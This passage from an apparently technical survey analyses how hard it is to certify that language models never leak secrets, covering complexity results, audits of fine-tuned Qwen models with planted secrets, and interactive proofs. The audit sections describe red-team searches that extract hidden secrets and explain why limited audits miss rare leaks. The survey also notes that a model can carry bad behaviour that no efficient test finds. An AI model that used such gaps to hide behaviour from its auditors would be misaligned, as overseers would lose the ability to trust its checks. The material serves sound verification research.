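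A second layer that attends to the whole prompt creates a difficulty that is harder to remove, even with one head per layer. Feng and Stiller use MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that at least K edges run between them. The prompt has one free bit for each vertex, which gives that vertex's group, followed by two fixed scratch tokens for each pair of vertices.

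At the scratch tokens for an edge, the first layer attends almost entirely to the bits of the edge's two endpoints and to some fixed tokens. A bit of 1 gets twice the weight of a 0. If z is the number of endpoints set to 1, the total weight is 3 + z at one scratch token and 4 + z at the other, and the two averages can be chosen so that, after scaling and shifting, they add up to

480/(z + 4) − 300/(z + 3) − 20

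This is 1 when z is 1, meaning the edge runs between the groups, and 0 when z is 0 or 2. The second layer averages these values over all the scratch tokens, and the model leaks if at least K edges run between the groups. Certifying that no prompt makes the model leak therefore means proving that no division of the graph puts at least K edges between the groups.

A triangle shows why the earlier method fails here. Any one of its three edges can run between the groups, so maximising each edge separately gives a total of three. But no division puts more than two edges between the groups, because each bit affects two edges. In the model with one global head, overlapping windows also share tokens, but a program can keep them consistent by remembering the last few tokens. Here it would have to remember almost the whole prompt.

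The leaking and safe prompts in this construction have clearly separated scores, so better numerical precision would not help. Certification is co-NP-complete even with only one local layer and one global head, if the local window can grow as the square root of the prompt's length.

### Designing a system that cannot leak

A developer might look for a modification, such as a system prompt, that stops every leak while preserving a list of required answers. Deciding whether such a modification exists within a given length limit is harder in general than certifying a given model. The problem asks whether there exists a modification that works for every prompt, and this combination of "there exists" and "for every" makes it complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

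A trusted filter gives the guarantee with one leak test per response. It replaces any response that fails with a fixed safe message, so no prompt can produce an output that the test counts as a leak. This proof is one sentence long however large the model is. The filter still misses any leak that the test misses, such as a secret written in a code that the test cannot decode.

### Prompts of any length

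Some questions about transformers are undecidable if prompts can be arbitrarily long, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any text makes a given encoder accept. An encoder reads a whole text and returns one result, as a spam filter does. The question is undecidable for encoders with hard attention and position information that can grow without limit. It remains undecidable even if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers a similar result for recurrent networks.

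With a length limit, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as in Feng and Stiller's set-up. If the limit is written in ordinary digits, a seven-digit number allows texts of over a million tokens, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length.

Arithmetic with a fixed number of bits also makes the question decidable, because the position information must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues show that the question can be decided in nondeterministic exponential time (NEXPTIME) for encoders with the periodic position information common in practice. If the position information can be arbitrary, the question is NEXPTIME-hard.

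*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives a still higher bound for a simpler model. Each attention head in this model picks exactly one position, and the network uses only the order of positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts, which one might want to know after compressing a model, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

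The proof uses texts that list the cells of a table row by row, with a binary number on each cell. At each cell, one attention head finds the previous cell and checks that the number has gone up by one. Another finds the most recent cell with the same number, which lies in the same column of the previous row. Together they can enforce rules between neighbouring cells along both rows and columns. With n-bit numbers, a row has 2ⁿ cells, enough to record the memory of a large computation, and each new row can record the computation's next step.

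A transformer of modest size can therefore accept only texts in which the table counts up to 2^(2ⁿ), so every text it accepts is at least that long. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion tokens, and for n = 10 it is about 10³⁰⁸. A tester who tried every text of feasible length would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that no text triggers the behaviour.

The smallest finite automaton equivalent to a transformer can have a doubly exponential number of states, so translating the transformer into an automaton would not help, even though an algorithm can compare two deterministic automata in polynomial time. The problem is somewhat easier for transformers whose heads attend only backwards and always select the earliest of several tied positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues place that case in NEXPTIME.

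These last results do not depend on P ≠ NP, because EXPSPACE-complete and NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. But deployed models have a maximum context length, which rules out the enormous texts that the proofs need and leaves the co-NP-complete problem.

### Testing without looking inside

A deterministic tester that can only query a model, and must always be right, has to try every prompt before declaring a domain safe. Suppose a domain has 4,096 prompts and the first 4,095 tested are clean. A model that leaks only on the last prompt could have given the same replies, so the tester can't rule out a leak without trying that prompt too.

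Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification needs domains with a compact description that a method can exploit, such as a finite automaton. They also consider training the model so that small changes to its input can never change its output much, but reject this because it weakens the selective attention that makes transformers useful and its certificates cover only tiny changes.

Knowing what kind of model is being tested may not reduce the number of examples needed to verify it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many labelled examples it takes to prove that a learned model computes exactly the intended function, in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. For some functions, a few examples are enough when the circuit is as small as possible, but allowing one extra logic gate can make the number exponential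 in the input's length. They prove a similar result for transformers only slightly larger than necessary. Tolerating a polynomial number of mistakes does not help, and tolerating a fixed percentage can leave exponentially many mistakes undetected.

### Audits with planted secrets

To measure how much a limited audit misses, Feng and Stiller checked every prompt in some domains. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse requests for them. Each prompt combined a role, a request, an output format and some contextual pressure, with eight choices for each, so there were 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret. Responses were up to 256 tokens long under greedy decoding, so checking every prompt for one secret took at most about a million forward passes.

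The test covered 48 pairs, each made up of a secret and a fine-tuned model, and ran one prompt at a time. Thirty pairs leaked, on anywhere from one to 722 prompts, and the other 18 were safe on the whole domain.

If w of the 4,096 prompts leak, an audit of B different prompts chosen at random misses all of them with probability

C(4096 − w, B) / C(4096, B)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With a single leaking prompt and B = 256, this is 1 − 256/4096, or 93.75%. The table shows how the risk falls as leaks become more common.

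| Leaking prompts | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |

Four of the 30 leaking pairs had exactly one leaking prompt, and 13 had seven or fewer. An audit of 256 random prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41.06% of the 30 pairs, mostly among those 13. If such an audit finds no leaks, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak.

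Better prompt selection helped but did not solve the problem. One rule favoured roles, requests and other components that had already produced leaks. With 256 prompts, it found a median of 27.55% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with the 6.25% expected from random choice, but it missed every leak for a median of 43.33% of pairs. The rule relies on earlier leaks, so it gives no useful guidance for finding the first one, which is all an audit needs to catch the problem.

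A larger experiment covered 423 pairs across nine model set-ups, using a search program that rewrote its own prompts and received partial credit for outputs that overlapped with the secret. On average, the program had failed to recover 82% of the secrets after 16 queries and 51% after 256. Feng and Stiller compared 30 of these pairs with complete checks. The search had recovered nothing from 15 of them after 256 queries, but ten of those 15 leaked on at least one of the 4,096 prompts in the domain.

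### The same prompts run in batches

Feng and Stiller also ran the complete checks in batches of eight prompts. In batches, 31 pairs and 2,489 responses leaked, compared with 30 pairs and 2,485 responses when the prompts were run one at a time. However, of the 2,658 cases that leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one.

For one secret in Qwen3-8B, the only leak in the batched run disappeared when the prompts were run one at a time. The domain was then safe under the audit's rules, although the model still contained the secret, which the search program had recovered with other prompts.

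Rounding is a likely cause. As Bergsträßer and colleagues point out, the result of adding floating-point numbers can depend on their order, and software may add them in a different order for a batch. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can then alter which one greedy decoding picks and all the text that follows. Feng and Stiller did not isolate the cause, because the two runs also used different code. When they repeated the single-prompt run in the same order, every output was the same.

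A guarantee therefore has to specify how the software runs the model, as well as the prompts and the decoding rule. If a service puts requests from different users in the same batch, a response might depend on the other users' requests, and the guarantee's domain would have to include the whole batch.

### Convincing a checker who cannot do the search

A safe model may have no short written proof of its safety, but a powerful prover could still convince a weak checker by answering its questions. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found such an interactive proof for counting satisfying assignments. Adi Shamir soon extended the idea to every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes checking both kinds of domain-wide guarantee.

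The counting protocol, called sum-check, starts by turning the leak test into ordinary algebra. For the three-variable example,

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)] × [1 − x₁(1 − x₃)]

is 1 on the four leaking prompts and 0 on the others. Suppose the prover claims that the sum over all eight prompts is 4.

1. The prover adds up f over all values of x₂ and x₃, leaving x₁ as an unknown, and sends the result, g(x₁) = 2 + x₁ − x₁².
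2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 4.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and asks the prover to show that f(5, x₂, x₃), summed over the four remaining cases, equals g(5) = −18.
4. They repeat this for x₂ and x₃. At the end every variable has a random value, and the checker calculates f once at that point.

If the true sum is not 4, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random number from a large range almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, and the last calculation then exposes the false claim. (Actual protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.) To certify that no prompt leaks under greedy decoding, the prover shows that the sum is 0.

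The checker's work grows only polynomially with the length of the prompt and the size of the model, but the prover has to compute the sums. With 300 free bits in the prompt, the prover must add up 2²⁹⁹ cases for each value of x₁ just to send the first message, unless it has a fast way to count. For a positive threshold under sampling, it must also account for the random choices for every prompt. Enumerating all 20-token prompts with all 20-token responses would take about 2 × 10¹⁸³ forward passes.

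Existing cryptographic proofs for language models aim only to show that a server ran the promised model correctly on one prompt. *Sable* (2026), which presents such a system based on sum-check, reports that earlier systems handled language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. Anyone can check such a proof later without the model's weights. The proof also requires the server to run one exactly defined integer calculation, which would rule out differences like those between the batched and single-prompt runs.

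A developer could use these proofs to certify a small domain one prompt at a time. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 4,096 prompts in one of Feng and Stiller's domains would take about 43 days on one such system. If users could add any three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 to a single prompt, proofs for all the resulting prompts would take more than three billion years.

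## What do worst-case results say about trained models?

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that gives the right answer for every autoregressive model. Their proofs use specially constructed models, so they do not show that any particular trained model is hard to verify. The exception is when the property can be any quick test of the output. Then no fast method can guarantee a relative estimate of Q(p), even for a single trained model with softmax, unless NP = RP. For simple properties, such as whether the output contains a password, the difficulty of verification depends on what structure training produces. Concentrated outputs help only with estimating Q(p) to within an additive error, and a low-rank table of next-token scores does not make Q(p) easy to compute in general.

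### One method for every model

Pachet and Roy make the model part of the input, and their proof encodes the formula it starts from in the model's description. Training a network on ordinary text is unlikely to produce such a description. Their theorem therefore does not rule out a method that works on a subclass of models, or one that is fast on most models people train but very slow on a few. A developer could also train a model to be easy to verify.

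Feng and Stiller answer part of this objection with transformers whose weights stay fixed while the prompt changes. But those weights come from a construction that imitates a Turing machine, not from training data. Feng and Stiller say it has not been established whether a pretrained model could realise the construction. Their experiments on Qwen models use greedy decoding, so they do not test the theorems about sampling.

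If the model is fixed, an analyst could study it in advance and store the results in a file to speed up later queries. For Feng and Stiller's sampling transformer, even years of study would probably not produce a file that makes every query on long prompts fast. If a file that grew only polynomially with the prompt's length were enough, every problem in PP would be in P/poly. PP contains NP, so every problem in NP would be in P/poly too, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

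This argument concerns growth, so it does not establish the length at which the file becomes too large. The theorem of Lin and colleagues has the same limitation. The strings on which a compact model must fail could be longer than any that a deployed model accepts.

### Concentrated outputs

A more specific objection is that trained models put most of their probability on a few continuations, whereas the models in the proofs spread it over exponentially many. Trained models often do concentrate their probability this way when the answers are short. BEAVER settled most privacy prompts in a few dozen forward passes, but it left nearly half of the code prompts undecided.

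Concentration does guarantee that a certified interval can be found quickly. Suppose that K outputs of at most L tokens hold all but a share δ of the probability. Among these K, the outputs with a probability of δ/K or less add up to at most δ, so the rest hold at least 1 − 2δ. A search like BEAVER's, with a tolerance of δ/K, finds the rest in fewer than L × K/δ passes, which gives a certified interval of width 2δ or less. If 100 outputs of 32 tokens hold 99% of the probability, the search needs fewer than 320,000 passes for a width of at most 0.02.

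For outputs of that length, sampling takes about 590,000 passes to estimate Q(p) to within 0.01, with a small chance of error, so concentration mainly removes that chance of error. It does not help with rare properties, because a leak with a probability of one in a million can lie entirely in the remaining 1%.

A small change to Pachet and Roy's model shows that a concentrated model can still be hard. Let it write "No." and stop with probability 0.99, and otherwise write m random bits followed by a password if the bits satisfy a formula. If N assignments satisfy the formula, then

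Q(p) = 0.01 × N/2ᵐ

One output now has 99% of the probability, so an estimate of zero for Q(p) is always within 0.01 of the truth. But Q(p) exceeds 0.5% exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula, so deciding whether it exceeds 0.5% is still PP-complete. The exact value of Q(p) still gives N, and an FPRAS for Q(p) would still decide satisfiability.

Rare leaks are easier to find when most of their probability is concentrated in a few outputs, as is often the case with memorised passages. But an upper bound on the leak probability must still account for all the outputs the search did not explore.

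### Can a trained model carry out a hard computation?

People who take the theorems more seriously point out that the hard models are small. Feng and Stiller's basic construction evaluates a formula with a depth-two circuit that has one unit for each clause and one more to combine them, so a formula with 1,000 clauses needs a core of 1,001 units. Their hard attention models have only two layers. Considering only small or shallow networks therefore does not remove the difficulty, although training may rarely produce such circuits.

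A prompt may be able to create worst cases even if training doesn't. A user could ask a capable model to write 50 random bits, check them against a formula in the prompt and answer "yes" if they satisfy it. If the bits were fair and the model never made a mistake, the probability of "yes" would be the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Gemini correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine, which suggests that a model can follow exact instructions.

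This argument is weaker if the model makes mistakes. If it gives the wrong answer in 1% of its runs, the probability of "yes" is only within 0.01 of the true fraction, and ordinary sampling can estimate the fraction that accurately. The error rate would have to be below 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, for the probability to show whether a formula with 50 variables has any satisfying assignment. The exact probability might still be hard to compute for a model that makes more mistakes, but this reduction would not prove it.

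The model could repeat the check and take a majority vote. If each check were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 21 checks would bring the error rate down to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. But a model that misreads a clause once will probably misread it again, and it also has to count the votes correctly. Feng and Stiller also note results showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can have bad behaviour that no efficient test finds.

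### Hard properties of any trained model

The model's mistakes don't matter if the property test, rather than the model, checks whether an assignment satisfies a formula. For any trained model, we can choose two tokens to stand for 0 and 1. An output has the property if its first m tokens are all from this pair and encode an assignment that satisfies a given formula, which is quick to test. Softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, so Q(p) is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

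An FPRAS that worked for this one model and every property of this kind would therefore decide satisfiability, which would imply that NP = RP. Nothing about the model's training matters, except that it uses softmax and can write outputs of any length. (The argument also assumes exact arithmetic and a decoding rule that never discards either token.)

Few people would want to know the probability of such a property, and the argument does not apply to estimates with additive error. But it narrows the disagreement about trained models to properties that are simple to check, such as a string match or a fixed length, where any difficulty has to come from the model.

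### Models that are easier to verify

A developer could choose an architecture that allows exact verification, and recurrent networks are one candidate. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that an RNN that stores D numbers with k bits each has at most 2ᵏᴰ hidden states, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton of that size. With 20 bits of memory, it would have up to about a million states, and a program could pair it with a DFA and compute Q(p) exactly. With a thousand 16-bit numbers, the limit is 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many to list.

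For transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits, the equivalent automaton is doubly exponential in size only in the worst case. The automaton for a particular trained transformer might be much smaller, but finding it would be a separate problem.

Feng and Stiller identify other cases in which it is tractable to determine whether any prompt leaks. The output of an attention layer without position information depends only on how many times each token appears. With four possible tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, a program would have to check 176,851 combinations of counts instead of about 10⁶⁰ prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and prompts of only 20 tokens, there would still be about 4 × 10⁷⁵ combinations.

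Coarse arithmetic can also make certification easier. Feng and Stiller's proof that certification is hard with two attention heads relies on very finely graded weights. If all the numbers are multiples of one unit that is not too small, a program can keep a table of every possible set of running totals, and certification takes polynomial time for any fixed number of heads. Ordinary low-precision formats do not guarantee such a unit, because the spacing between floating-point numbers varies with their size. Feng and Stiller do not train any models in these classes, so their results do not show how much capability a developer would have to give up.

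### Low-rank tables of scores

Another kind of structure could arise without special design. A model's next-token scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities, can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every combination of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the score for that token after that beginning and continuation. If the table has rank r, every row is a linear combination of r reference rows.

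A transformer's last layer guarantees part of this structure. It multiplies a vector of a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix, so the part of the table with empty continuations has rank at most a few thousand, even with a vocabulary of 50,000. The architecture does not guarantee low rank over long continuations, which is a much stronger condition.

A model whose whole table of scores had low rank r would be easier to imitate. Someone who knew its scores after r reference beginnings could predict its scores after any other beginning from r coefficients. But the copy would also be autoregressive, and finding the probability that its output has a given property would still require a sum over all its outputs.

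This differs from the Hankel matrix used to extract weighted automata, whose entries can be the probabilities of whole strings. Low rank in that matrix makes the probabilities easy to add up. Scores are close to logarithms of probabilities, and a linear relation between logarithms does not carry over to sums of the probabilities.

An example shows that the sum can be hard even when the table has low rank. Take a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, and let a model write its output in two stages, using only the tokens 0 and 1:

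1. It writes 300 random bits, which give each variable a value.
2. It then writes 96 tokens for each clause. Each of these is 1 with probability 0.9 if the bits satisfy the clause, and with probability 0.1 if they do not.

For beginnings of any given length, later scores depend only on which clauses the bits so far satisfy. Those scores are a linear function of 1,000 yes-or-no values and a constant, so the rank is at most 1,001, which is less than the width of many large transformers.

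Let the property be that every token in the second stage is 1. An assignment that fails a clause contributes at most 9⁻⁹⁶ times as much to Q(p) as a satisfying assignment. There are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, so all the failing ones together contribute at most about 5% as much as one satisfying assignment. Dividing Q(p) by the contribution of one satisfying assignment and rounding down therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments. The same construction works for formulas of any size, with more repetitions as the number of variables grows. Computing Q(p) is thus #P-hard for models with low-rank tables, and no FPRAS for Q(p) exists for these models unless NP = RP.

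The repetition also makes the extreme scores used in earlier proofs unnecessary, since every next-token probability here is between 0.1 and 0.9. But the property's probability is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, so the example doesn't show that more common properties of low-rank models are hard to estimate.

### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

A proof that a problem is NP-hard or #P-hard gives no running time for an input of a particular size. Researchers often used the exponential-time hypothesis to argue that such problems take fully exponential time, until OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026.

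Both new algorithms also count solutions. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the number of satisfying assignments in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which works for any fixed number of variables per clause. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

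2^(c × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant c. By late November there was also a simpler refutation, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The saving grows very slowly. The table shows the exponent relative to n, the exponent for trying every assignment. These figures assume that c is 1 and logarithms are to base 2.

| Variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
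| 300 | 106% |
| 1 million | 97% |
| 1 trillion | 84% |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 32% |

Because of its large constants, Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm would beat the best earlier ones only on formulas too large to write down. Majdoddin calculated the crossover points in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover is at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, or about 2⁴²⁰ with Majdoddin's improvements. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the improved crossover is at a number of variables of about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, and Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm of the same basic design could help with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

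Even a modest increase in the number of variables cancels the theoretical gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of requiring a chosen set of points in a network to be connected. A natural formula for this condition uses about n log n variables for n points, which is too many for the new algorithms to beat exponential time in n.

### What the refutation changes for verification

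The refutation does not affect the NP-hardness, #P-hardness and PP-hardness results for Q(p). It removes support only from claims that relied on the hypothesis to show that verification must take fully exponential time.

Feng and Stiller made one such claim about attention models with a local window of R tokens. Their hard instances encode MAX-CUT, the graph-splitting problem from the previous section, for graphs with few edges. Two clauses can represent each edge. Both are true if the edge's endpoints are in different groups, and only one is true otherwise. Majdoddin shows that the new method takes subexponential time to count the assignments that satisfy any given number of clauses. Anyone who recovered the graph from the model's weights could therefore certify these instances in subexponential time. Other models with the same window might still require exponential time.

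Slightly weaker claims can rest on an older conjecture. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed that, for any constant c below 1, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of every formula of length L in time 2^(L^c). The new algorithms are consistent with this. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds still hold under the old conjecture with slightly smaller exponents. If the window in Feng and Stiller's proof grows in proportion to the formula, as it must to prove a fully exponential bound, the conjecture implies that certification cannot take time 2^(R^0.99) multiplied by a polynomial in the input size.

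Brunner and colleagues also consider a counting version of the conjecture. If it holds, counting a formula's satisfying assignments takes nearly exponential time even when every clause has only two variables. The description of Pachet and Roy's model grows in proportion to the formula's size, so the same bound applies to computing Q(p) exactly, even when it is easy to tell whether Q(p) is zero.

A stronger conjecture, also open, is that when clauses can have any length, no algorithm decides satisfiability much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, for example in time 2^(0.99n) times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Pachet and Roy's construction accepts clauses of any length, so if the conjecture is true, deciding whether Q(p) is above zero can take nearly as long as checking every sequence of random bits that the model might write.
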